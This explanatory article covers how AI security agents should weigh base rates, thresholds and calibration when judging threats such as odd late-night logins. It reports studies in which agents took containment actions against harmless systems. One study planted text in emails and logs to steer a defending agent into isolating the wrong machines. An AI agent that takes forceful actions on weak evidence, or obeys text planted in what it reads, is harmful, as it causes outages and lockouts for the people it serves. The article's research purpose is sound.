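# Calibrated threat assessment by AI agents: false alarms, missed threats and ambiguous evidence

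## What a threat-assessing agent decides and how it can be wrong

Threat assessment means judging whether something an observer has noticed is hostile or harmless. Radar crews, intelligence analysts and bank fraud teams do this work, and organisations now give part of it to AI agents. These agents are language models (the technology behind chatbots) with tools that let them search records, send messages or disconnect a computer. The evidence is rarely clear, and sometimes an opponent has tampered with it.

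An agent that guards a company's network might see an administrator's account log in at 3 a.m. from a country it has never logged in from before. Administrators can change almost anything on a network, so attackers have good reason to steal their accounts. The administrator may be travelling to a conference, or someone else may have the password. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) lists attackers who use a legitimate user's identity among the main things a detection system has to catch. They are still hard to detect because the login itself is valid.

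The agent can raise an alarm or stay quiet, and the login either is an attack or isn't, which gives four outcomes.

| | The login is an attack | The login is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent raises an alarm** | Hit | False alarm (false positive) |
| **The agent stays quiet** | Miss (false negative) | Correct rejection |

A miss gives an intruder access to the network. A false alarm takes half an hour of an analyst's time, or locks out an administrator who was logging in from abroad to repair a server, which then stays broken. Nearly all of the agent's cases are correct rejections, which do no harm and which nobody notices.

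### Probability, threshold and action

Each outcome depends on a probability, a threshold and an action, which people often confuse. The probability is the agent's estimate of how likely the login is to be an attack. The threshold is the level at which the agent raises an alarm or acts, and it should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. The action is what the agent then does, such as texting the administrator, demanding a second proof of identity, locking the account or cutting the machine off from the network. Security staff call the more forceful steps containment. A 5% chance of an attack is enough to justify a text message but is weak grounds for shutting down the payroll server.

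The probability needs the most explanation because people's intuitions about it are often wrong. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 logins like this one, late at night and from a new country, is an attack. This is the base rate, which is how often real threats occur among the cases the agent examines, before it looks at the evidence in any one case. The agent then sees that the account has opened a store of personnel files that this administrator has never touched. Suppose intruders do that in half of all attacks, and genuine administrators do it in 1 login out of 100. The evidence is then 50 times more likely in an attack than in a genuine login, but the probability of an attack is still only about 5%, because so few of these logins are attacks.

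Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a different answer:

P(attack | evidence) = (0.5 × 0.001) / (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.048

Out of 100,000 such logins, 100 are attacks, and 50 of those involve the personnel files. Of the 99,900 harmless logins, 999 also involve the personnel files. The agent therefore faces 1,049 logins that look the same, of which 50, or about 4.8%, are attacks. The evidence raises the probability of an attack nearly fiftyfold, but the result is still low because only 0.1% of all these logins are attacks.

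The same evidence would justify a 34% probability of attack if 1 such login in 100 were an attack, and 0.5% if the figure were 1 in 10,000. A company seldom knows the true base rate, because it never finds out about some of the attacks it misses. A language model may also assume a base rate it picked up in training. Much of the writing about strange logins at 3 a.m. follows a break-in, so a model trained on such accounts could easily overestimate the chance that one is an attack.

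Axelsson worked through the consequences for a small installation with a few dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion touched ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 were related to an attack. A detector that caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only 1 harmless record in 100,000 would still be wrong in a third of its alarms. If the false alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Catching 70% of intrusions instead of all of them would have a much smaller effect, reducing the share of real alarms from 66% to 58% at the lower false alarm rate. The false alarm rate matters more because harmless records are so much more numerous. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022), from the US Army Research Laboratory, found that the problem persisted two decades later and that the field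 had little understanding of how low the false alarm rate has to be.

Accuracy is also nearly worthless as a score when threats are rare, because an agent that never raised an alarm would still be right about 999 of every 1,000 logins in the example.

### Failing at one part only

An agent can get its probability estimate, its threshold or its action wrong while the other two are sound. For example, it might ignore the base rate and estimate a 70% chance that the login is a threat. Even if its threshold is a sensible 20% and its action, a call to the administrator, is proportionate, it will disturb an innocent person about 19 times out of 20. A better threshold or a gentler action would not correct the estimate that causes these false alarms.

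Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how much of the loss from bad decisions came from wrong probabilities and how much came from not acting on the reported probability. They gave models a table of past cases and a new case, and asked in separate conversations for a probability and for a decision under stated costs. They had built the data, so they knew the right answer to both. Several leading models with step-by-step reasoning switched on made no errors when the cases had at most one feature to weigh. With five features, they made errors, mostly in the probabilities. GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off had trouble acting on probabilities, choosing the right action under the stated costs only 87% to 90% of the time even when the researchers gave it the probability.

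The threshold itself can also be wrong. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two small models on a test of when to call an outside tool. The models had almost the same accuracy (0.65 and 0.64, giving equal weight to cases that needed the tool and cases that didn't) and distinguished the two kinds of case about equally well. But one rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while the other called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. Two agents like these, if put in charge of the network, would get the same score but need opposite corrections. Telling an agent what threshold to use may not fix the problem. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) instructed models to act above a given probability, then inferred the thresholds they actually used from their choices. Weaker models deviated from the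 instructed threshold, and did so differently when the researchers expressed the same threshold as a bet or as a pair of costs. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they plotted, stayed closest to the instructed threshold.

The clearest case of agents taking wrong actions comes from computer security. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) had four models respond to a simulated break-in, where they could read logs and emails, isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts while the attacker advanced. Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they also acted against harmless targets. GPT-5.2 took containment action in all 40 of its episodes and made at least one wrong move in 82.5% of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted in 62.5% of its episodes and made a wrong move in 45%. Both models are now old, but the results show a lack of restraint,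 which means holding back an action until the evidence for it is sufficient. Barnes calls the failure a "calibration gap", although the benchmark scores actions and not probabilities. Nobody recorded how likely the models thought each target was to be hostile, so a low threshold for acting may explain some of the wrong moves, but failure to spot the attack does not. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found a similar problem in text-based grid worlds, a much simpler setting, where some failures arose in turning available information into action and not from a lack of information.

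An agent can also make the right decision because an error in its probability and an error in its threshold cancel out. If it estimates a 40% chance that the login is an intrusion when the correct figure is 4.8%, but raises alarms only above 50%, it will correctly stay quiet. If someone then notices that 50% is far too high a threshold for network intrusions and lowers it to 10%, the agent will flood the company with alarms, and people will blame the new threshold rather than the inflated probabilities. Sun and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in models whose actions were sometimes better than their reported probabilities would justify.

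### Calibration and sensitivity

A probability can be good in two different ways. One is calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the standard illustration, from Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), 30% of the events to which a forecaster assigns a probability of 30% should occur in the long run. If the agent on the network is calibrated, about 48 of every 1,000 logins it rates at 4.8% should be attacks.

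Sensitivity is how well an observer tells threats from harmless events, whatever its readiness to raise alarms. The idea comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals. The theory pictures the evidence as two overlapping bell curves, one for harmless events and one for threats, with the threshold as a line across them. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks, measured in standard deviations:

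d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. An agent that catches 84% of attacks and raises alarms on 16% of harmless logins has a d′ of about 2. If its operator makes it more cautious about raising alarms, it might catch 50% of attacks and flag only 2.3% of harmless logins. Its d′ is still about 2, because its threshold has moved but its ability to tell attacks from harmless logins hasn't changed.

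An agent can have calibration without sensitivity. If it assigned 0.1% to every 3 a.m. login, regardless of what the account did next, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 1 in 1,000 is an attack, but it would not help anyone tell attacks from harmless logins. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) illustrates this with two hypothetical models answering factual questions. One is 90% confident in every answer and is right 90% of the time. The other is 95% confident when right and 60% confident when wrong, and is right 80% of the time, so it is overconfident on average. The usual calibration score favours the first model, but only the second model's confidence helps a user judge which answers to doubt.

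The reverse case is an agent that gives 90% to every attack and 60% to every harmless login. Its probabilities are badly calibrated, but its sensitivity is perfect because any threshold between 60% and 90% sorts the logins without error. In principle, this fault is easy to correct. The operator checks how often each past score turned out to be an attack and replaces the score with that frequency. This correction doesn't help an agent that cannot tell attacks from harmless logins.

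However, the repair needs a record of outcomes, which builds up slowly when threats are rare. On the figures above, a company would need about 9,500 night-time logins from new countries, more than most companies will ever have, to collect 100 in which the account opened the personnel files. About five of those 100 would be attacks.

### Ordinary and adversarial ambiguity

Some of the doubt about the 3 a.m. login comes from wrong or missing data. The service that matches internet addresses to countries makes mistakes, the travel calendar is out of date, and an hour of logs is missing. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from security operations centres, the teams that watch over an organisation's network. One manager described a language model that kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious, because a large encrypted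 transfer in the middle of the night looks just like data theft. The model made this mistake because it didn't have the backup schedule, not because anyone was trying to fool it.

Adversarial ambiguity is uncertainty that an opponent creates or exploits, either by hiding an attack among normal events or by making harmless events look like an attack. Unlike noise, it can change how strongly a piece of evidence indicates an attack. The figure of 50 in the example depended on how intruders behaved. Once they learn that opening personnel files attracts attention, they may do it in 5% of attacks instead of 50%. The evidence is then only five times likelier under attack, and the right probability falls from 4.8% to 0.5%. An agent that still reports 4.8% is calibrated to the intruders' old behavior. It will also miss most attacks if it waits for the files to be opened before raising an alarm.

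Attackers can also manipulate the agent's judgment. Axelsson noted that an attacker may gradually teach a system that learns what is normal to accept his activity. The newer danger is that attackers can make harmless things look hostile, now that agents can act on what they read. Barnes planted text in the simulated emails and logs to steer the defending agent's actions, including towards containing the wrong systems. A real attacker who managed this would cause an outage through the defender's own actions.

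### Where these agents work

Security operations are the furthest along in using AI to assess threats. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees told Thurner and colleagues that it already used a language model to sort "impossible traveler" alerts, which are triggered when one account logs in from two distant places too quickly for anyone to have traveled between them. Most interviewees still wanted a person to check the model's output. Intelligence analysts also use chatbots, and one chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship's cargo nearly led US forces to board it, according to a CNN report carried in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). AI companies screen requests to their own models for signs of misuse, but a question about a toxin may come from a student or a poisoner.

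Most practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues thought that a language model in security should lean towards false alarms over missed threats and leave the checking to people. One analyst saw little harm in locking an account by mistake, since an administrator can unlock it the next day. A manager worried more about a model that wrongly blocks a business partner or isolates a critical server. Both had real consequences in mind, but they were picturing different actions. Which error should a defensive agent prefer, if it will sometimes make both? And how closely can training make its probabilities match the evidence when real attacks are rare and attackers try to mislead it?

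## Where to set the alarm threshold

Radar operators faced this problem before computer networks existed. A faint echo from an aircraft looks much like random noise, so an operator who reports every flicker will raise many false alarms, and one who waits for a strong echo will miss some aircraft. In two papers from 1947 and 1948, J. I. Marcum worked out how the chance of detecting an echo depends on its strength relative to the noise. Fehlner, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, called the papers definitive.

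A group at the University of Michigan turned this kind of mathematics into a general theory in the 1950s. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote the mathematical papers, and Spike Tanner, David Green and John Swets applied them to human perception. Green and Swets later wrote the field's best-known book, *Signal detection theory and psychophysics* (1966). Peterson, Birdsall and Fox showed the main result in 1954. As *Theory of signal detectability* explains, the best detector works from the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if there is a threat divided by its probability if there isn't. The ratio was 50 for the administrator's account that opened the personnel files.

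### Two curves and a line

Suppose the agent reduces everything it knows about a login to one number, a suspicion score. Of the theory's two bell curves, the harmless one then peaks at 0 and the attack one at d′, both with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is the line c, which psychologists call the criterion. The share of each curve to the right of the line gives the two rates:

hit rate = Φ(d′ − c)

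false alarm rate = Φ(−c)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is the inverse of Φ. The threshold c cancels out in d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), so d′ stays the same wherever the threshold lies.

In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy gives the example of an observer who spots 47 of 60 signals and reports a signal in 21 of 60 trials that had none. The hit rate is 0.783 and the false alarm rate is 0.35, so d′ is 0.784 + 0.385, or about 1.17.

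Moving the threshold from right to left raises both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. With a d′ of 2, the curve rises from a 50% hit rate at 2.3% false alarms to 98% at 50%. A detector that flagged logins at random would follow the diagonal. A higher d′ bends the curve towards the top left corner, where the agent catches every threat and raises no false alarms. Reaching a higher curve requires better evidence or better use of it, because changing the threshold only moves the agent along its current curve.

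Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, shows that accuracy depends on where people set their threshold as well as on how well they can tell two things apart. In one example, two people try to pick out 25 faces they have seen before from 25 new ones. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones, while the other has rates of 98% and 50%. The first person seems to have a better memory, being right 84% of the time against 74% for the second, but both have a d′ of 2, which means they can tell old faces from new ones equally well.

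The area under the ROC curve is a popular summary of a detector's performance, especially in machine learning. Landy proves that it equals the chance that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless event. For a d′ of 2, that chance is 92%, which sounds excellent.

### The threshold that costs least

Let p be the probability that a login is an attack, given everything the agent has seen. Raising an alarm then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm, and staying quiet has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when p is above

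p* = C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a false alarm and a missed threat are equally harmful, the agent should raise an alarm when it estimates the probability of a threat at above 50%. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1/101, or just under 1%. The agent doesn't need to adjust the threshold for the base rate because its probability estimate already includes it.

The same rule can be written for the evidence alone. The odds of an attack after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the agent should raise an alarm when the likelihood ratio is above

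β = (P(harmless) / P(attack)) × (C_FA / C_miss)

This is the odds against a threat multiplied by the ratio of the two costs. On the bell curves, the line belongs at

c = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula comes from working out where the attack curve is exactly β times as high as the harmless one.

In Landy's derivation, both costs are differences between outcomes. The cost of a miss, C_miss, is how much worse it is to miss a threat than to catch it, so it counts only the damage that an alarm would have prevented. If the intruder has copied the personnel files before anyone can respond to the alarm, C_miss is close to zero, even though the theft may be a disaster for the company.

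### A worked example

In the late-night login example, 1 in 1,000 logins is an attack. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm and the agent has a d′ of 2, then β is 999/100, or 9.99, and the threshold should be 1 + ln(9.99)/2, or 2.15. The hit rate is then Φ(−0.15), or 44%, and the false alarm rate is Φ(−2.15), or 1.6%.

Out of 100,000 logins, 100 are attacks. At the threshold that costs the company least, the agent catches 44 of them and raises about 1,570 false alarms, so it misses 56% of attacks and 97% of its alarms are false.

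The rarity of attacks alone would raise the threshold by 3.45 standard deviations, but treating a miss as a hundred times worse than a false alarm lowers it by 2.30. Landy describes the same conflict for airport baggage screeners, who almost never see a bomb but must not miss one. In experiments, people usually move their threshold in the right direction, but less than is optimal in theory.

Lowering the threshold a little further would catch more attacks, but each extra attack caught would bring more than 100 extra false alarms, which is worse than missing the attack. Raising it would prevent fewer than 100 false alarms for each extra miss. So if the stated costs are right, an operator who raises the threshold only because 97% of the alarms are false makes matters worse.

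The table shows what happens if the agent becomes more sensitive. The total counts each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 100.

| Agent, per 100,000 logins | Attacks caught, of 100 | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| d′ = 2, best threshold | 44 | 1,570 | 7,170 |
| d′ = 2, threshold lowered to catch 77 attacks | 77 | 10,240 | 12,560 |
| d′ = 3, best threshold | 77 | 1,170 | 3,490 |

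With a d′ of 3, the agent catches 77 attacks instead of 44, raises fewer false alarms and halves the total cost. An agent with a d′ of 2 could also catch 77 attacks by lowering its threshold, but it would raise nearly nine times as many false alarms as the agent with a d′ of 3, and the company would be better off with no agent. Even at a d′ of 3, about 94% of alarms are false.

A company might get most of this improvement from a second source of evidence. If the travel calendar distinguished attacks from harmless logins as well as the suspicion score did, and its errors were independent of the score's, combining the two would give a d′ of about 2.8 (√(2² + 2²)).

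These figures depend on the bell curves having the right shape. Swets pointed out that d′ assumes a form of ROC curve that real data often don't follow, and Wixted recommends the area under the ROC curve as a more robust measure. But an agent looking for rare threats sets its threshold far out in the tail of the harmless curve, and the area is a poor guide to the tail. If strange but innocent logins are more common than a bell curve predicts, the agent will raise more false alarms than the formula suggests, so the company has to count them.

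### How many false alarms can people accept?

Axelsson started from how many false alarms people will tolerate. For his small installation, he wanted at least half of all alarms to be real. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested to him that even this was optimistic, because most people would already have lost faith in a device if half its alarms were false.

He therefore asked for a detector that caught 70% of intrusions with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. On the bell curves, that takes a d′ of about 4.8. In the published tests he compared with this target, several systems had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, so between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would have been real. The best systems that looked for known attack signatures came close to the target. But in the largest test, run for the US defence research agency DARPA, detection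 rates fell sharply for unfamiliar attacks.

Those systems are now more than 25 years old, and Axelsson admitted that his base rate was a guess and that he had treated all intrusions as equally hard to detect. But the argument doesn't depend on the particular systems. In the worked example, an agent with a d′ of 2 could catch only one or two attacks in every 100 if half of its alarms had to be real.

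An agent whose alarms are 97% false is acceptable under the cost formula, but Axelsson would reject it. The difference lies in what a false alarm is assumed to cost. If each one takes half an hour of an analyst's time, 1,570 false alarms take 785 hours, which a large company might gladly spend to stop 44 break-ins. But if the analyst stops reading the alarms carefully, each false alarm also makes the analyst more likely to miss the next real one. That added risk belongs in C_FA, and it could raise the best threshold a long way. Axelsson's 50% is best read as a rough guess at this hidden cost, made when there was no research on how security staff respond to false alarms.

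### The case for leaning towards false alarms

People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast because they want it to go off in a fire. Randolph Nesse, who studies evolution and medicine, thinks natural selection set the body's defences in the same way. In *What's Your Law?* (2004), he proposed that a defence such as vomiting or panic should switch on whenever it does less harm than it can be expected to prevent. This rule is equivalent to using the threshold p*. For example, a defence that does 1 unit of harm, and prevents 101 units if the threat is real, is worth using whenever the probability of the threat is above 1/101.

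When defences have little downside, false alarms will therefore greatly outnumber responses to real danger. Nesse calls this "normal and optimal, albeit terribly distressing". It also explains why doctors can often suppress a cough or a fever without harming the patient. In most cases, the body didn't need the response.

The smoke detector principle is a good argument for a low alarm threshold when false alarms do little harm, but a much weaker one when they do serious harm. If wrongly shutting down the payroll server does half as much harm as missing a break-in, the threshold p* is 33%, and an agent that shuts the server down at a 1% probability of a break-in is making a mistake.

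Haselton and Buss (2000) argued in *Error Management Theory* that if one kind of error was consistently more harmful to reproduction during human evolution, selection would have biased judgement towards the less harmful error. Their main example was men overestimating women's sexual interest, on the theory that a missed opportunity reduced a man's number of descendants more than a rejection did. They also predicted that women would underestimate men's commitment. Johnson (2013) applied the idea to engineering, climate policy and international security, including the question of when to act against a state that might be developing nuclear weapons. A person who mistakes a stick for a snake loses very little, and perhaps a government should also err towards false alarms.

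This is a weak defence of an AI agent that sees threats everywhere. Evolution had a very long time to adjust panic to its consequences, but nothing similar has adjusted a language model's suspicions to their consequences for a particular company. If its training has made a model too suspicious, there is no reason to expect it to be too suspicious by the right amount.

### Why the cost belongs in the threshold

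McKay and Efferson (2010) raise a deeper objection in *The Subtleties of Error Management*. They distinguish biased behaviour, which is making one kind of error more often than the other, from biased belief, which is holding probabilities that differ systematically from what the evidence supports. If one kind of error does more harm than the other, that justifies biased behaviour but doesn't by itself justify biased belief, because a person with accurate beliefs can act on a lower probability.

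Their example is George Clooney in a bar. Suppose he minds rejection so little that he will approach any woman who has at least a 1% chance of being interested, and he knows that 2% of women are. He will approach every woman he meets and be rejected 98% of the time, even though he has no false beliefs about his chances. In their model, the lowest probability that justifies acting is again p* = 1/(1 + R), where R is how many times worse the more serious error is than the milder one.

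McKay and Efferson also show why counting an agent's alarms isn't enough to work out what it believes. A high alarm rate could come from overestimating the threat, overestimating the harm a miss would do, or treating a miss as harmful in situations where it isn't. An agent with accurate probabilities and a 1% threshold raises almost exactly the same alarms as one that multiplies the odds of an attack by 100 and uses a 50% threshold.

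If an agent both inflates the odds of a threat and lowers its alarm threshold, it counts the harm of a missed threat twice. The table uses the same 100,000 logins and a d′ of 2, with 1/101 rounded to 1%.

| Odds of an attack | Threshold | Attacks caught, of 100 | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1% | 44 | 1,570 | 7,170 |
| Multiplied by 100 | 50% | 44 | 1,570 | 7,170 |
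| Multiplied by 10 | 1% | 84 | 15,860 | 17,450 |
| Multiplied by 100 | 1% | 98 | 55,980 | 56,130 |

If an agent assumes that 1 login in 100 is an attack when the true figure is 1 in 1,000, it multiplies the odds of an attack by about 10. With an alarm threshold of 1%, it then raises an alarm for a login whose true chance of being an attack is 0.1%. The agent behaves as if a miss were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, though nobody chose that ratio. If it multiplies the odds by 100, it flags more than half of all harmless logins.

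This can easily happen by accident. Engineers often remove most of the harmless cases from a detector's training data to give the rare attacks more weight. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves how far to change the balance for a given pair of costs, but also argues that the change has little effect on some standard learning methods. Where it does work, removing 99 of every 100 harmless examples multiplies the detector's estimated odds of an attack by 100, which fully accounts for a hundredfold cost. If the security team later lowers the threshold to 1% to account for the same cost, the company ends up in the last row of the table.

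An inflated probability also causes problems when the agent has several actions to choose from. The agent can compare one probability with the threshold for each action, but only if that probability is accurate. The login in which the account opened the personnel files had a 4.8% chance of being an attack, which justified only a text message. If the agent multiplies the odds by 100 to make sure it sends the text, it will report 83%, which would also justify shutting down the payroll server.

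McKay and Efferson make an exception for cases where something prevents a person from forming accurate beliefs, perhaps because the brain would need too much energy to do the calculation. Errors in the safer direction are then better than errors in the other. In their example of an approaching object, the best solution is to estimate its arrival time correctly and get ready early, but if the estimate has to be wrong, an early estimate is better than a late one. They add that anyone who defends a biased belief in this way needs to say what the constraint is.

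Some studies suggest that human beliefs are biased, not just human behaviour. In a 1982 experiment that McKay and Efferson discuss, men and women watched the same conversation, and the men saw more sexual intent in the woman taking part than the women did. Both groups had the same evidence, so it is hard to see how both could be right, unless their earlier experience had given them different but reasonable expectations.

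There is usually little need to distort an AI agent's probability to get cautious behaviour, because a programmer can apply a threshold to it in ordinary code. Distortion is easier to justify when the model makes the whole decision itself and doesn't reliably follow the threshold in its instructions, as Smolin and Wilder found with weaker models. Even then, the distortion would have to reflect the relative harm of false alarms and missed threats, and someone would have to adjust it whenever those harms or the available actions changed.

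### What the formula leaves out

The formula needs a ratio of costs that companies rarely know, and the best threshold depends heavily on it. With a d′ of 2, if a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold catches 10 attacks in 100 with 48 false alarms. If a miss costs 100 times as much, it catches 44 attacks with 1,570 false alarms, and at 1,000 times, it catches 84 with 15,860. Two sensible managers could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the harm done by a stolen password, especially since a few stolen passwords cause ruinous losses while most cause no serious harm.

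Even a rough idea of the cost ratio may be enough to choose between two detectors whose ROC curves cross, where one is better at low false alarm rates and the other at high ones. *Cost Curves* (2006) repeats a warning that a summary averaged over all possible cost ratios is worthless if the real ratio is known to lie on one side of the crossing point. A company looking for rare intrusions will usually care about low false alarm rates, where a detector with a larger area under its curve may be worse.

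The formula also treats each login as a single choice between an alarm and silence. In practice the agent can often wait for more evidence, and *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies for how long to wait before acting on a signal. Waiting may raise d′, but it gives an intruder more time. The formula also assumes that nobody reacts to the threshold, although an intruder may learn to stay just below it and a rival state may treat a defensive alert as preparation for an attack.

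The threshold also depends on whose harms are included in C_FA. McKay and Efferson imagine an airport guard who singles out passengers whose clothing makes them look Muslim. The guard estimates that 99% of terrorists and 20% of peaceful people dress that way. Because terrorists are so rare, almost everyone the guard stops is an innocent person who is delayed and humiliated. A guard who leaves these harms out of C_FA will think the searches are nearly harmless.

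An agent's operator can make the same mistake without any ill will. Suppose a company counts only its own half hour of work when its agent wrongly locks a customer's account, though the customer loses nine times as much. The company thinks a missed attack is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, but it is only 10 times as bad once the customer's loss is included. The threshold should then be about 9% instead of 1%. At a d′ of 2, this change would reduce the number of harmless accounts locked per 100,000 logins from 1,570 to 48. The agent would also catch 34 fewer attacks, some of which would have hurt customers too.

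## How far a language model's stated confidence can be trusted

An alarm threshold of 1% works only if about 1 in 100 of the logins that the agent rates 1% likely to be attacks really are. But a language model produces text and has no built-in measure of how likely an attack is. Engineers have four main ways of getting a probability from it, which can give quite different numbers for the same login.

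### Getting a number out of a model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. If the agent has to answer "attack" or "harmless", an engineer can look up the probability it gave to "attack". This is the probability of writing that word, which can differ from the probability of an attack. A model that could equally well write "attack" or "intrusion" splits the probability between them. A model that reasons at length before answering will often give its final word a probability near 100%, because the reasoning has already settled which word comes next. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) points out that the method also needs access to these probabilities, which closed commercial models often don't give.

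It is simpler to ask the model for a percentage, but the answer is also generated text, and the model may write "90%" because confident analysts write that way. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, describes research suggesting that these percentages come from imitating the training text and don't reflect the model's uncertainty.

An engineer can also ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday. The disagreement shows that the model was guessing. But when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. Repetition doesn't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. For example, an agent without the backup schedule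 could flag the nightly backup as a threat in every trial.

Asking an agent the same question many times and counting its answers is an especially poor way to measure small probabilities. If the agent correctly judges that a login has a 4.8% chance of being an attack, and it has to answer in one word, it should say "harmless" every time. The estimated probability of an attack would then be zero.

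The last method is a probe, a small program that engineers train to predict from the numbers inside the model whether its answer is right. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that these numbers contain such information. To build a probe, engineers need access to the model's internals and past cases with known outcomes, and a probe trained on last year's alerts may not work for a new kind of attack.

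### Scoring the probabilities

The test for all four kinds of number is whether they match how often the events happen. Suppose a simple filter passes 1,000 suspicious logins to the agent, which gives each one a 5%, 30% or 80% chance of being a threat.

| Stated probability | Logins | Attacks | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 16 | 2% | 3 points |
| 30% | 150 | 15 | 10% | 20 points |
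| 80% | 50 | 20 | 40% | 40 points |

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against stated probability, and a calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal. This agent overestimates the threat in every group, so its points all lie below the diagonal.

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of logins in each group:

0.80 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.074

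So the agent is off by 7.4 points on average, but by 40 points on the logins most likely to make it act. Real models give many different percentages, so researchers usually sort them into bins, often ten bins, each ten points wide.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where an attack counts as 1 and a harmless login as 0. Lower is better. If the true probability is p and the agent states c, the expected score is

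p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The agent can't reduce p(1 − p), the uncertainty left in the evidence. The rest of the score is zero only if the agent states exactly p, so honest reporting gives the best score. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses this property to train agents.

The agent in the table has a Brier score of 0.056. An agent that gave every login the average rate of 5.1% would score better, at 0.048, even though it couldn't tell one login from another. Replacing the stated 5%, 30% and 80% with the observed 2%, 10% and 40% would improve the first agent's score to 0.041. That agent could already distinguish the logins, but its inflated probabilities worsened its score.

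### Why rare threats hide bad calibration

Both scores are much less informative when attacks are rare. In the earlier example, 100 of the 100,000 late-night logins were attacks. The account opened the personnel files in 1,049 of those 100,000 logins, 50 of which were attacks. The table compares three agents.

| What the agent reports | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% for every login | 0 | 0.00100 |
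| 4.8% if the account opened the files, 0.05% if not | 0 | 0.00098 |
| 60% if the account opened the files, 0.05% if not | 0.006 | 0.00418 |

The agent that always says 0.1% is useless, but its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is only about 2% worse than that of the agent that reads the evidence correctly. The agent that says 60% overstates the threat more than twelvefold whenever it reports one, but its average error is only 0.6 percentage points because 99% of its cases are uneventful logins that it rates correctly.

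Ten equal bins make the problem worse, because every probability below 10% falls into the same bin. Suppose an agent gave 0% to the logins that opened the personnel files and 0.101% to all the others, which is the wrong way round. Its average would still be 0.1%, so its calibration error would be zero. An alarm threshold of 1% also falls inside that bin. A company checking its agent's calibration therefore needs much narrower bins at the low end and a separate score for the logins that look suspicious.

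### Good calibration before training as a chatbot

Early results were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and measured the probability the model assigned to the token "true". Their 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on questions from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests.

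Kalai and colleagues explain why a model might start out calibrated. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text and is penalised whenever it gives a low probability to what comes next. If it consistently gave its favoured answers too much probability, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the error. Calibration doesn't make the model accurate, though. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated pretrained model must invent some facts. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

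Developers then train the model further to make it a useful assistant, often through reinforcement learning that rewards the answers people prefer. This step can damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showing that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this training but not after it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes such damage partly to rewards for confident answers, whether or not they are right.

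Kadavath and colleagues saw the same problem in their own models, but largely fixed it on three tests by raising the temperature to 2.5. Temperature is a setting whose higher values make a model's probabilities less extreme. On a question with two possible answers, this change turns 99% into 86%. Using the same temperature for every answer was enough, which suggests that the training had exaggerated the probabilities without destroying the information in them.

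None of this removes the risk that a model has picked up too high a base rate for attacks from its training text.

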